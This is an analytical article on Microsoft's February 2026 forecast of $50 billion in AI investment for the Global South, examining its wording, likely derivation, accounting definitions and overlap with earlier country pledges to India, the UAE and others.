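# Microsoft's $50 billion pledge for AI in the Global South

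## What did Microsoft announce in New Delhi?

In February 2026, Microsoft announced that it was "on pace to invest" $50 billion by the end of the decade to bring artificial intelligence to the Global South, a loose term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. It made the announcement around the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, a meeting of governments, technology companies and researchers, and tied the money to a five-part programme that ranges from data centres to teacher training. Microsoft said it was investing because people in richer countries use AI at about twice the rate of people in poorer ones, and the gap is growing.

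Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, set all this out in a blog post, *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026). The post is dated 17 February, but news agencies reported it on the 18th, and Smith told the summit audience on the 19th that the news had come out "yesterday morning". The time difference between the United States and India presumably explains the two dates.

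### "On pace"

Microsoft says it is on pace to spend $50 billion, which is weaker than promising to spend it. Its spending will reach that total if it continues as expected. If Microsoft slowed down in 2028, it would miss a forecast rather than break a promise. In the same post, Smith and Crampton write that Microsoft "committed" to helping 20 million people earn AI credentials by 2028, but they do not use that word for the $50 billion.

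Microsoft described where its spending was heading, but much of the press reported a commitment. Sultan's Reuters wire story kept "on pace to invest", but Cyprus Mail's *Tech giant Microsoft targets AI divide with 50bn investment pledge* (2026) ran the Reuters text under a headline that turned the forecast into a pledge. Some articles used both wordings. Ziady's CNN story, *Microsoft pledges $50 billion to tackle AI inequality*, begins with "on track to invest" and later refers to the company's "$50 billion commitment". Deccan Herald's *Microsoft to invest $50 bn on AI infra in Global South* (2026) opens with the statement that Microsoft "will invest" the money, two paragraphs before quoting Smith's "on pace to spend". An unsigned web page, AI Global Invest's *Microsoft's $50 Billion AI Investment in the Global South*, describes Microsoft as committed to "up to" $50 billion, which makes the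 statement firmer but also turns the expected total into a maximum. "Pledge" has stuck as a convenient short name.

The transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Brad Smith* (2026) gives a different deadline, quoting Smith as telling the summit that Microsoft would reach $50 billion "by the end of this year", and the summary above the transcript repeats the date. This is almost certainly a mistake. Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) covers the same speech and gives the end of the decade. The transcript also contains other errors. It repeats a line near that sentence, and later has "data providence" where Smith must have said "provenance". Reaching $50 billion by the end of the year would also be far out of scale with Microsoft's other spending. By Ziady's figures, the company put roughly $80 billion into data centres worldwide the year before, more than half of it in the United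 States.

Neither the post nor the speech gives a starting date, so "by the end of the decade" could cover money that Microsoft had already spent. Smith came closest to giving one in an interview at the summit, NDTV's *The world's largest AI classroom is in India*, where he said the investment would come "between now and the end of the decade". Deccan Herald, citing Smith, reports that the total includes $17.5 billion that Microsoft had already announced for India two months earlier.

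### The summit

The Delhi meeting, held from 16 to 20 February, was the fourth in a series of international AI summits and the first in the Global South. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* lists the earlier ones as Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Rai (2026), in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts about 300,000 participants in Delhi, delegations from over 80 countries and some 20 heads of state.

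The summit series had changed its focus since its founding event at Bletchley Park, which was called the AI Safety Summit. The Indian hosts centred the agenda on the benefits of AI and who gets them. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes this as a decisive turn away from theoretical hazards. In *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports that some policymakers thought the turn had come a year earlier, in Paris, and found that Delhi often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. The week was very well suited to announcing a large investment in poorer countries, and several other companies also used it to do so.

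Governments left the summit with a non-binding declaration. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that 91 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, had endorsed it by 24 February. In the full text, reproduced in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), the signatories call for affordable access to AI in all countries and "take note" of several voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks. Leading AI companies separately made two voluntary commitments, to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in neglected languages. Both overlap with work Microsoft listed in its programme.

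### The programme and its vocabulary

Smith and Crampton divide the programme into five parts:

1. Microsoft builds data centres that serve the Global South, and works with local network companies towards a goal of extending internet access to 250 million people there, 100 million of them in Africa.
2. It gives schools and nonprofits technology, grants and discounts, and it trains people in AI skills, partly through Microsoft Elevate, a programme that it launched in July 2025.
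3. It supports the collection of language data and the building of models and tests for languages in which AI works less well than in English.
4. Its researchers develop AI tools with local partners for local problems, above all in farming, and a new project on food security starts in Kenya.
5. It measures how far AI use has spread in each country and shares data with outside bodies such as the World Bank, which is preparing a Global AI Adoption Index.

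Microsoft calls the aim of the whole programme "AI diffusion", meaning the spread of AI use through a population. This is different from the ability to make AI. A country could reach very high diffusion using only models from abroad.

Most of the remaining terms belong to the first part. A data centre is a building full of computers that runs software and AI models for users elsewhere. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a company sells computing services, so that a bank or a ministry can rent computing power instead of buying machines. Capital expenditure is the money a company spends on lasting assets such as buildings, chips and cables, which it records separately from running costs such as wages. Microsoft's announcement uses "invest" more broadly, and under the second part Smith and Crampton also count training, cash grants, donated technology and products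 sold below the market price as investment.

Microsoft's fiscal year runs from July to June and is named after the year in which it ends, so the "last fiscal year" in its February 2026 post is fiscal year 2025, from July 2024 to June 2025. The post gives its five parts headings of equal size, which is misleading about where the money goes. Its only annual spending figures are for two of the parts: more than $8 billion for data centres and more than $2 billion for schools, nonprofits and skills. The only sum given for any of the other three is $5.5 million for a call for African language projects, which Microsoft's AI for Good Lab leads with the Gates Foundation and the Masakhane African Languages Hub, with some funding from the British government.

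"Global South" is the least clearly defined of these terms. Sultan explains it to Reuters readers as developing, emerging or lower-income countries, mostly in the southern hemisphere, though India and Mexico, the two countries Microsoft names first, are both north of the equator. Ziady calls its opposite, the Global North, a catch-all for developed and high-income countries. In their post, Smith and Crampton neither define the term nor list the countries it covers. They mention India, Mexico and "countries in Africa, South America, Southeast Asia, and the Middle East". The Middle East includes some of the world's richest states, so it is unclear whether a data centre in the Gulf would count towards the $50 billion.

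### The comparison with electricity

Smith and Crampton use the history of electricity to argue that the problem is urgent. For more than a century, they write, unequal access to electricity "exacerbated" a growing economic gap between North and South, and an AI divide would extend that gap through the next hundred years. They also argue that poorer countries, with their young and growing populations, could grow fast enough to catch up if their people get AI and use it well. This "might even" be the century's biggest opportunity to do so, they write.

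In his speech two days later, Smith compared AI to electricity. Electricity was what economists call a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and raises productivity in every industry. Prosperity followed electricity, which reached different places at very different speeds. Smith said that the first power plant in lower Manhattan started up 144 years ago, and 700 million people still have no electricity. He described AI as the next general-purpose technology, and said it may do more than any other this century to close or widen the economic divide.

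The speech makes a stronger claim than the post. According to the post, unequal access to electricity made an existing gap worse, but the speech attributes the economic divide to a technology divide "more than anything else". Digital Watch's transcript contains no evidence for ranking technology above every other cause. Causation also ran the other way, since countries that were already rich could afford power stations and grids. The post's weaker claim is easier to believe and is enough to support Smith and Crampton's argument.

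Smith had used the comparison for a different purpose in January 2025, when he argued that the United States must lead the world in AI, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says AI is 'the electricity of our age'* (2025). A year before that, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he had talked about access to electricity itself. GZERO Media's *AI for all* reports that he said constant talk of AI as the next thing did the Global South "a tremendous disservice". He said the electricity, broadband and device divides had to close first, and the AI divide could close "on top of" them.

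AI can spread much faster than electricity did, because anyone with a phone and a signal can use a model that runs on another continent. But it can only spread that way among people who already have power and a connection, which makes the analogy with electricity awkward. For the 700 million people without electricity, the lack of power also keeps them from using AI. Smith and Crampton list electricity among the things the Global South needs and describe Microsoft's work on internet access in some detail, but they name no project to bring power to people's homes.

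### What Smith added in his speech

In his speech on the 19th, Smith reduced the five parts to three needs: infrastructure, skills, and AI that works in local languages and on local problems. He also went beyond the post in several ways. First, he said Microsoft's billions would not be enough, so other private investors and governments would have to contribute. Governments would also have to help create demand for AI, which he called "the only way to get the wheels of the market spinning". This is a plainer statement than any in the post that the data centres are a business and need paying customers. Governments will often create that demand by buying cloud services, which Microsoft sells.

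Smith said employers would have to do part of the training by adopting AI tools and teaching their staff to use them. He then turned to worries about jobs, which are not in the post. People inside the hall were mostly enthusiastic about AI, he said, while many parents outside it were asking what AI would mean for their children. He answered with the example of the washing machine, which cut the time for a load of laundry from six to eight hours, almost always of a woman's work, to 30 minutes. People then washed their clothes more often, expected them to be cleaner, and still had time left over for other things.

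The story is a good one about housework but offers less to the parents. A family that buys a washing machine keeps the hours it saves, but when an employer needs fewer hours of paid work, the employer keeps the savings unless something else changes. Smith acknowledged that better jobs would not come easily and that companies and governments would have to help people through the change.

Smith's last addition was a complaint that each summit, though a proud moment for its host, is cut off from the meetings before and after it. Smith wanted clear goals, common ways of measuring, and the same question asked every year: "Did we make 12 months of progress" since the last meeting? The announcement gives little information for answering that question about the $50 billion. Smith and Crampton give a total, a closing date and one past year of spending, but no yearly targets or breakdown by country.

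## How was the $50 billion figure reached, and how much of it is new money?

Microsoft probably reached $50 billion by multiplying one year of its spending on the Global South by five. Smith and Crampton do not show the calculation, but they give figures for fiscal year 2025 of $8 billion for data centres and $2 billion for schools, nonprofits and skills, which total $10 billion. If this is how Microsoft got its total, it can meet the pledge without spending more in any year than it did before the announcement.

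### Five times ten

The sum is an inference, but the phrase "on pace" supports it, since people usually use it to project a current rate forward. Chief executive Satya Nadella used it this way on Microsoft's July earnings call, when he said the company was "on pace to automate over 100 million patient encounters" with its healthcare software that calendar year, including 28 million in the latest quarter (Microsoft, 2026, *Microsoft FY26 Fourth Quarter Earnings Conference Call*). Four quarters at that rate would total 112 million, which fits his figure.

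Microsoft could also have added up its building plans country by country. Deccan Herald reports that the total includes $17.5 billion for India, which fits either method, since the Indian money would be part of each year's spending. But a country-by-country total of exactly five times the base year's spending would be something of a coincidence, even allowing for rounding.

If the sum is right, $50 billion is a cautious forecast, because both base figures are minimums ("more than") and Smith and Crampton write that Microsoft has "steadily increased" its infrastructure investment in these regions. A company whose spending is rising would normally expect to spend more over the next five years than five times what it spent in the base year.

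Most of the money was still unspent in February 2026, but Microsoft had already announced some of it, including the sum for India. It is harder to tell whether any of it goes beyond what Microsoft would have spent anyway, though the base figures suggest that the company could meet the pledge with very little extra spending.

### When the decade ends

The yearly rate also depends on the dates. In *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE*, a post from late 2025, Microsoft wrote of "the end of this decade, in 2029". Others took the phrase to mean 2030, as in Telecomlive's *Microsoft says on pace to invest $50 billion by 2030-end*. The starting date is also unclear. The table divides $50 billion by the number of years on each reading. Microsoft did not publish these yearly figures.

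| Microsoft counts from | Average per year to the end of 2029 | Average per year to the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024, when the base year began | $9.1 billion | $7.7 billion |
| July 2025, when fiscal year 2026 began | $11.1 billion | $9.1 billion |
| February 2026, the month of the announcement | $12.9 billion | $10.3 billion |

On the most generous reading (top right corner), Microsoft could cut its yearly spending by almost a quarter and still reach $50 billion. If it had spent at the base rate until it announced the pledge, it would already have spent about $16 billion of that total.

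Microsoft's own statements best support the most demanding reading, at the bottom of the 2029 column. In his interview with NDTV, Smith puts the start at the time of the summit, and the UAE post puts the end of the decade in 2029. On this reading, Microsoft would have to spend an average of 29% more per year than in the base year. Steady growth of 8 to 9% a year from fiscal year 2025 would be enough, which is modest by Microsoft's standards. According to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*, the company's capital expenditure in the last quarter of fiscal year 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier.

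The simple five-year sum fits better if Microsoft means the end of 2030, or if it counts five fiscal years that began before the summit. Microsoft has not made clear which period it means.

### What Microsoft counts as investment

Microsoft uses the word "invest" broadly, as its UAE plan shows. The total there includes a $1.5 billion purchase of shares in the Emirati AI company G42, as well as capital expenditure, local operating expenses and the cost of goods sold. Microsoft planned to spend $7.9 billion there from 2026 to 2029, about 70% of it on capital expenditure and the rest on running the business. Sina's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a later plan for four Gulf states as also combining capital and operating spending.

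The $8 billion in the base year may cover a narrower range of spending. Smith and Crampton call it "datacenter infrastructure", which sounds like buildings and equipment, but they do not say whether it also includes electricity, staff or rent.

On the July call, chief financial officer Amy Hood said that roughly two thirds of the quarter's capital expenditure went on short-lived assets, mainly processors. If spending in the Global South had the same mix, over $5 billion of the yearly $8 billion would buy equipment that Microsoft must replace long before the buildings wear out. Hood also said that higher component prices had added to the cost, and such increases reduce what $8 billion can buy.

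The $2 billion for schools, nonprofits and skills combined cash, donated technology, training and discounts, but Smith and Crampton do not say how much came from each.

It is odd to call a discount an investment. The usual way to value a discount is to subtract what the customer paid from the normal price and multiply by the number sold. If a software subscription normally costs $100 a year and a school pays $20, the seller can report $80 of support, although it has handed over no money and has received $20.

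The seller's real cost is what it spends to supply the subscription. Microsoft's annual report for fiscal year 2026 lists $281.7 billion of revenue for the previous year and $87.8 billion of direct costs for making and delivering what it sold, or about 31 cents per dollar of revenue. At this average rate, the $100 subscription costs $31 to supply. After the school pays $20, the seller loses $11 but can count $80. The average is only a rough guide, since one more copy of a word processor costs almost nothing to supply, while an AI service uses expensive chips every time someone asks it a question.

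The seller may not have given up $80 of income either, because many schools would never have paid the full price. The discount can still be worth a great deal to the school, since it may be the only reason pupils have the software.

Discounts are also hard to find in a company's accounts. Microsoft records revenue at the amount it expects to receive, so it would record the school's subscription as $20 of sales and would not record the $80 discount as spending.

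Microsoft may also be counting some of the money twice, because donated cloud services run in data centres. A new data centre in India could count towards the $8 billion, and free computing time in the same building could count towards the $2 billion. Smith and Crampton do not say whether they corrected for this.

None of this changes the total much, because four fifths of the base figure would remain even if Microsoft had spent no cash on schools, nonprofits and skills. The larger uncertainty is in the data centres.

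### Data centres "serving" the Global South

Smith and Crampton write of data centres "serving" the Global South, which is a looser term than "located in", because cloud computing crosses borders. A data centre in Europe can process a question typed in Senegal, and one in Mexico can do work for a company in Texas.

Microsoft needs a rule for deciding which spending counts toward the $50 billion, but it has not published one. If a data centre in India cost $1 billion and did 40% of its work for customers in rich countries, Microsoft could count the full $1 billion based on the data centre's location, or $600 million based on where its customers are.

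The choice matters more for data centres in rich countries, because Microsoft spends much more on them. If $8 billion of the roughly $80 billion in Ziady's worldwide figure was for the Global South, about $72 billion was for everywhere else. Crediting 5% of that to users in the Global South would add $3.6 billion, almost half of the reported $8 billion. Smith and Crampton follow their figure with a list of places where Microsoft has built, which suggests that most of the $8 billion was spent locally, though they do not say that all of it was.

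The Global South has no defined borders, so it also matters whether Microsoft counts the Gulf as part of it. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, reports that Microsoft plans to spend at least $10 billion in that region by 2030, equal to a fifth of the $50 billion. If the pledge includes the Gulf, a good part of the total could go there, leaving considerably less for poorer countries than if the Gulf were excluded.

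### A shrinking share

The $8 billion was about a tenth of Ziady's worldwide figure. Since then, Microsoft's total spending has grown much faster than the pledge requires. Constellation Research puts its capital expenditure for fiscal year 2026 at more than $145 billion. In October 2026, Hood expected about $170 billion for the calendar year (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

If yearly spending on data centres for the Global South had stayed at $8 billion, it would have fallen to about 5.5% of Microsoft's total capital expenditure in fiscal 2026 and 4.7% of the expected total for calendar 2026. These shares are approximate, partly because capital expenditure includes more than data centres, but the decline is clear enough. Hood also expected more than $50 billion of capital expenditure in the last three months of 2026 alone, as much as Microsoft expects to invest in the Global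 South by the end of the decade.

If the Global South kept its one-tenth share of Microsoft's data-centre spending, it would receive about $17 billion in calendar 2026. With another $2 billion a year for schools, nonprofits and skills, Microsoft would reach $50 billion in under three years. So either Microsoft will pass its $50 billion forecast well before the end of the decade, or the Global South's share of its data-centre spending will fall by about half.

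In Microsoft's favour, even spending a flat $8 billion a year means giving up computing capacity elsewhere. Hood said on both calls that customers wanted more capacity than Microsoft could supply. If Microsoft sends chips to Mexico or South Africa, it cannot install them in Virginia, where it could also sell computing time on them.

Comparisons over time need some care, because in July 2026 Microsoft raised its assumed lifespan for a data centre building from 15 years to 25. This affects which leases count as capital expenditure. Accountants treat a lease that covers a large enough share of a building's useful life much like a purchase, so it is included as a "finance lease". They treat a shorter one as rent, an "operating lease", and leave it out. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building that lasts 15 years but only 60% of one that lasts 25, so it can now be left out.

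This change lowered Microsoft's forecast of capital expenditure for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion but did not change its actual spending (Fortune, 2026). The forecast later fell to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity. If Microsoft measures its Global South investment as capital expenditure, the new rule could lower that figure too. A proportional cut would reduce a yearly $8 billion by about $0.6 billion, with no change in what Microsoft builds.

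### What an outsider can check

Outsiders cannot use Microsoft's annual report to confirm the $8 billion, because the report divides revenue and long-lived assets, such as buildings and equipment, into only two geographical groups, the United States and "other countries". At the end of June 2026, Microsoft had $175.2 billion of these assets in "other countries", which include Germany and Japan as well as India and Kenya.

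This division assigns assets to the country of the company that legally controls them, not the country where they are located, so a data centre in Africa that belonged to an Irish subsidiary would count as Irish. During fiscal year 2025, assets in the "other countries" group grew by $26.6 billion. That increase could include an $8 billion investment in the Global South, but it could also include one of $4 billion or $16 billion, so it does not confirm the amount.

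In their prepared remarks on the July and October earnings calls, Nadella and Hood gave no spending figures for the Global South. Nadella said Microsoft had added 88 data centres in fiscal year 2026 and another 24 in the following quarter, the latter "across 5 continents". The first six analysts to speak on the October call asked about returns, cloud growth, customers, AI models, profit margins and pricing. Investors have little reason to press Microsoft on its Global South spending, which is a twentieth of its capital expenditure.

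Early press coverage also included little about how much of the $50 billion was new money. In a short Reuters story, Sultan mentions the $17.5 billion for India alongside the $50 billion but doesn't say whether the larger figure includes it. Deccan Herald did clarify this, but didn't establish whether Microsoft would have spent the money anyway.

The nearest thing to an update since February is the Gulf plan of September 2026, which covers only one region. Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026) says the plan runs from "now" to 2030, but its subheading quotes Microsoft as "sustaining all the investments we planned", which makes it hard to tell new money from old. The Iran war had raised doubts about the region, so it was news that Microsoft was keeping to its existing plans, even if it was not adding to them.

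Microsoft was more precise in its UAE post, where it complained of "a rhetorical race to announce ever larger, sky-high numbers" and gave start and end years and separate amounts for shares, capital expenditure and running costs. It also separated what it would have spent by the end of 2025 from what it planned to spend afterwards. For the $50 billion, it would need to publish the same details, plus a list of countries, its rule for data centres that serve several regions, and the prices it uses to value donations and discounts. Microsoft may not want competitors to see its plans for each country, but yearly regional totals published after the money is spent would reveal very little.

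## How does the figure relate to Microsoft's earlier pledges to single countries?

When Microsoft announced the $50 billion, it had probably already promised about half of it to two countries. Its December 2025 pledge to India and the unspent part of its pledge to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) add up to $25.4 billion for 2026 to 2029. Smaller pledges to Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, plus the last year of an older pledge to India, bring the total to nearly $32 billion. That would leave about $18 billion for every other country and for anything new in these seven. These totals are estimates based on Microsoft's separate announcements; Microsoft did not publish them. They depend on whether Microsoft counts the UAE, one of the world's richest countries, as part of the Global South.

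### The pledges

The table lists the main investment totals that Microsoft announced for countries in these regions from 2024 onwards. The last row shows its later plan for four Gulf states.

| Country | Announced | Amount | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | April 2024 | $1.7 billion | Four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure, AI training for 840,000 people |
| Malaysia | May 2024 | $2.2 billion | Four years | Infrastructure, training, a national AI centre, cybersecurity |
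| Mexico | 2024 | $1.3 billion | Three years (assumed) | Cloud and AI |
| Brazil | September 2024 | 14.7 billion reais ($2.7 billion) | Three years | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
| India | January 2025 | $3 billion | 2025 and 2026 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training |
| UAE | Late 2025 | $15.2 billion | 2023 to 2029 | Data centres, running costs, shares in G42 |
| India | December 2025 | $17.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Cloud and AI infrastructure, training, running costs |
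| UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait | September 2026 | More than $10 billion | To 2030 | Capital and running costs |

Microsoft announced the Indonesian figure in Jakarta on 30 April 2024 and the Malaysian figure in Kuala Lumpur two days later. It gave no figure for Thailand that spring. Fortune (2024) reports only that Microsoft promised "significant commitments" to the country's cloud and AI industries.

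In September 2024, Microsoft pledged 14.7 billion reais to Brazil, or $2.7 billion according to Reuters' *Microsoft to make $2.7 billion cloud, AI investments in Brazil* (2024), and called it its largest single investment in 35 years there. Because the pledge is in reais, its dollar value changes with the exchange rate. A 10% fall in the real would reduce Brazil's contribution to a dollar total by about $270 million. Microsoft had announced $1.3 billion for Mexico shortly before, a figure that appears in BNamericas' *Microsoft pledges US$2.7bn in AI, cloud investments for Brazil*. The table leaves out an older $1.1 billion plan to build Microsoft's first cloud region in Mexico because that region is already in use.

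Microsoft has also promised South Africa an "additional" 5.4 billion rand, or roughly $300 million at 18 rand to the dollar. Among these pledges, it is the only sum for data centres in an African country, and it equals 0.6% of the $50 billion.

Microsoft also spends money in countries for which it has not announced a total. It opened its first cloud regions in Chile and Qatar, reported that construction was complete on three sites in Saudi Arabia, and said it intended to build in Kuwait. Smith and Crampton mention Kenya only in connection with food, farming and language projects. So a country missing from the table may still be receiving a good deal of money.

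Microsoft gave the most detail about the UAE. By the end of 2025, it expected to have spent just over $7.3 billion there: more than $4.6 billion on data centres, $1.5 billion on the G42 shares, and more than $1.2 billion on local running costs and the cost of goods sold. If the $50 billion covers only spending from the summit onwards, only the $7.9 billion planned for 2026 to 2029 can count towards it, including more than $5.5 billion for data centres. Comparing the UAE total of $15.2 billion with the $50 billion would then make the UAE's share look almost twice as large as it is.

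### Two pledges to India

Microsoft announced its first $3 billion for India on 7 January 2025. IndBiz, the Indian government's investment site, reported in *Microsoft announces US$3 billion AI and cloud investment in India* (2025) that the money would fund the expansion of Microsoft's cloud regions, work with partners such as the telecoms company Jio, and AI training. Eleven months later, Microsoft added $17.5 billion, its largest investment in Asia, and said it was on track to spend the first $3 billion by the end of 2026.

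Both pledges cover 2026, but they probably don't include the same money, because Microsoft said the larger one "comes on top of" the smaller. By August 2026 news reports were adding them together. Rediff's *Microsoft Boosts India's Digital Infrastructure With Fourth Cloud Region* (2026), for example, gives a commitment of $20.5 billion. That is the right total for 2025 to 2029, but it is too large to subtract from a $50 billion pledge that starts in 2026, because Microsoft had presumably spent about half of the smaller pledge's $3 billion by then.

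The larger pledge was unchanged in September, when Nadella reaffirmed Microsoft's commitment to India at a forum in Seattle. Open Magazine's *Satya Nadella Backs India's AI Potential* (2026) gives the same amount and four-year period.

The first pledge works out at $1.5 billion a year and the second at about $4.4 billion, nearly three times as much, but Microsoft defined the second more broadly. It includes "ongoing operations", which Microsoft says include its workforce of more than 22,000 people in Bengaluru, Hyderabad, Pune and other cities. Microsoft already employed people in India before the pledge, so some of the $17.5 billion would have reached the country anyway.

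Microsoft has not published what this workforce costs. If each employee costs $50,000 a year, including salary, office space and equipment, the total would be $1.1 billion a year, or $4.4 billion over four years, a quarter of the whole pledge. At $80,000 each, the four-year cost would be $7 billion, or 40% of the pledge.

Many of these employees are engineers who build products that Microsoft sells worldwide, including Copilot Studio, its tool for making AI assistants. Their salaries benefit India, and a country with thousands of experienced AI engineers is better placed to start its own AI companies. But paying someone in Hyderabad to improve a product for a bank in Frankfurt does very little to bring AI to Indian farmers or schools.

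This makes it harder to tell how the India pledge fits into the $50 billion. The base-year figures include no separate amount for engineers' pay. If the $50 billion includes the whole $17.5 billion India pledge, Microsoft must be using a broader definition for the forecast than for the base year. If it includes only the data centres and training, more of the total is left for other countries.

### How much is left for everyone else?

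There is good evidence that the $50 billion includes India's money, but it is less direct than it first appears because Deccan Herald was paraphrasing Smith. In the quoted words, Smith mentions $17 billion for India and then $50 billion for the Global South without saying that one includes the other. But Smith and Crampton list India first among the places where Microsoft built data centres in the base year, and a forecast based on that year's spending would be very unlikely to exclude India.

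The calculation below includes the UAE for now, but the only evidence for doing so is the phrase "the Middle East" at the end of the same list.

The table estimates the spending left from January 2026 to the end of 2029, the four years covered by the India pledge and the rest of the UAE pledge. It assumes that Microsoft spends each of the smaller pledges at a steady rate. At the start of 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia each had about 28 of 48 months left and Brazil had about 21 of 36, so the table counts about seven twelfths of each pledge. It counts the same fraction of Mexico's, assuming that pledge runs for three years like Brazil's. South Africa's pledge is small enough to count in full.

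| Pledge | Amount falling in 2026 to 2029 | Left of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| India, December 2025 | $17.5 billion | $32.5 billion |
| UAE, remaining part | $7.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| India, January 2025 | $1.5 billion | $23.1 billion |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | $2.3 billion | $20.8 billion |
| Brazil and Mexico | $2.3 billion | $18.5 billion |
| South Africa | $0.3 billion | $18.2 billion |

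Microsoft's pledges to Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico run out in 2027 and 2028, but it is unlikely to stop spending there. Continuing at the same rate until the end of 2029 would take $4.6 billion of the remaining $18.2 billion, leaving $13.6 billion for everything else.

Microsoft's programmes for schools, nonprofits and skills would cost $8 billion over the four years at the base-year rate of $2 billion a year. The table already includes some of that, because several of the country pledges include training. If it included all $8 billion, Microsoft would have $13.6 billion for data centres in countries without a pledge, a group that includes Nigeria, Egypt, Bangladesh, Vietnam, Colombia, Chile and Thailand. If it included none of the $8 billion, Microsoft would have $5.6 billion for those countries, or $1.4 billion a year.

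This remainder is not a budget, because Microsoft may well spend more than $50 billion. The estimate also changes a good deal with the assumptions. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption | Left of $50 billion |
|---|---|
| As calculated above | $18 billion |
| Microsoft counts from July 2024 | $10 billion |
| Microsoft counts to the end of 2030, and spending in India and the UAE continues at the same rate | $12 billion |
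| Microsoft leaves out running costs in India and the UAE | $25 billion |
| Microsoft leaves out the UAE | $26 billion |

If the $50 billion is counted from an earlier date, less of it remains after subtracting the old pledges, because more of them then count, including all of the first $3 billion for India and about $3.5 billion that Microsoft had already spent in the UAE. The row on running costs is the roughest of the five because it uses Microsoft's own figure of $2.4 billion for the UAE and the illustrative figure of $4.4 billion for India.

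None of the rows leaves more than about half of the $50 billion for new countries and new projects, and the amount still open was probably between a fifth and a half of the total. A minister in a country without a pledge who read in February that Microsoft would invest $50 billion in the Global South might reasonably have overestimated how much was still available.

Adding up the headline amounts is even more misleading. The eight amounts in the first table, the rand amount for South Africa and the $50 billion come to about $104 billion, but more than half of that is double counting or money Microsoft had spent before 2026.

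### The Gulf plan of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, Smith told Reuters that Microsoft planned to spend more than $10 billion across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait between then and 2030. Geo News carried the interview. TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) gives the period as "through 2030".

Smith would not break down the total by country or project, and gave security as one reason. That is understandable, since attacks during the Iran war had hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the UAE. But it leaves outsiders to work out whether the total includes the $7.9 billion Microsoft had already promised the UAE.

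The four-country total almost certainly includes whatever was left of the UAE money. Smith said Microsoft was not only keeping to its pre-war plans but "in fact adding to them", so the total should include the existing plan for the UAE. Both totals also combine the same kinds of spending. If the UAE money were separate, Microsoft could have announced more than $16 billion for the region, and it had good reason to give the larger number.

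If so, the plan includes less new money than the headline suggests. Spent at a steady rate, the $7.9 billion comes to just under $2 billion a year. Microsoft would have spent about $1.4 billion of it by late September 2026, leaving $6.5 billion to spend through the end of 2029. That would leave $3.5 billion of the $10 billion for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait and for additions in the UAE.

But the plan runs a year longer than the UAE pledge if "through 2030" means to the end of that year. If spending in the UAE continues at the same rate in 2030, it would take up about $8.4 billion of the $10 billion. The other three countries would then share $1.6 billion over more than four years, or less than $400 million a year. That seems low for countries where Microsoft has opened, built or promised cloud regions. Perhaps "more than $10 billion" means well above $10 billion, or Microsoft expects to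 spend less in the UAE after its current expansion.

Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million by 2030 on undersea and overland cables across the Middle East. Warner treats the cables as part of the $10 billion plan, while Geo News mentions them separately. Either way, the sum is too small to change the total much. Microsoft works with two national AI companies, Saudi Arabia's Humain and Qatar's Qai, but Smith said it did not intend to invest in them as it had in G42, so the plan probably does not include large purchases of their shares.

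With the new plan, Microsoft would spend between $9 billion and $11 billion in the Gulf from 2026 to 2029, depending on whether the $10 billion runs to the end of 2029 or 2030. The calculation above used $7.9 billion. If all the Gulf spending counts towards the pledge, the amount left for other countries falls from about $18 billion to between $15 billion and $17 billion.

### Do rich Gulf states count as the Global South?

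Whether the four Gulf states count as part of the Global South depends on whose definition Microsoft uses. The World Bank classes all four as high-income, but Sultan's definition also includes developing and emerging countries. All four belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, and stock-market investors commonly class them as emerging markets. A company could therefore include them under an existing definition.

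Microsoft probably includes the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait in the figure. These are the countries in its own headlines about data centres in the Middle East, and it is hard to see which others Smith and Crampton could have meant.

The UAE may account for a large part of the $8 billion that Microsoft reported for the whole Global South in fiscal year 2025, the base year. Microsoft spent more than $4.6 billion on data centres in the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2025. If that spending was spread evenly, it came to between $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion a year, or roughly a fifth of the $8 billion.

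Counting the UAE fits badly with the reason Microsoft gave for the pledge, the gap in AI use between North and South. In late 2025 Microsoft ranked the UAE first in the world, with 59.4% of its population using generative AI. Singapore was second at 58.6%, and no other country was above 50%. Microsoft wrote at the time that its challenge in the UAE was "keeping pace" with demand. That is a sound commercial reason to build there, but more data centres in the country with the highest rate of AI use will do little to close the divide.

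The pledges also differ per person, with $7.9 billion coming to roughly $700 for each of the UAE's about 11 million people and $17.5 billion coming to about $12 for each of India's about 1.45 billion.

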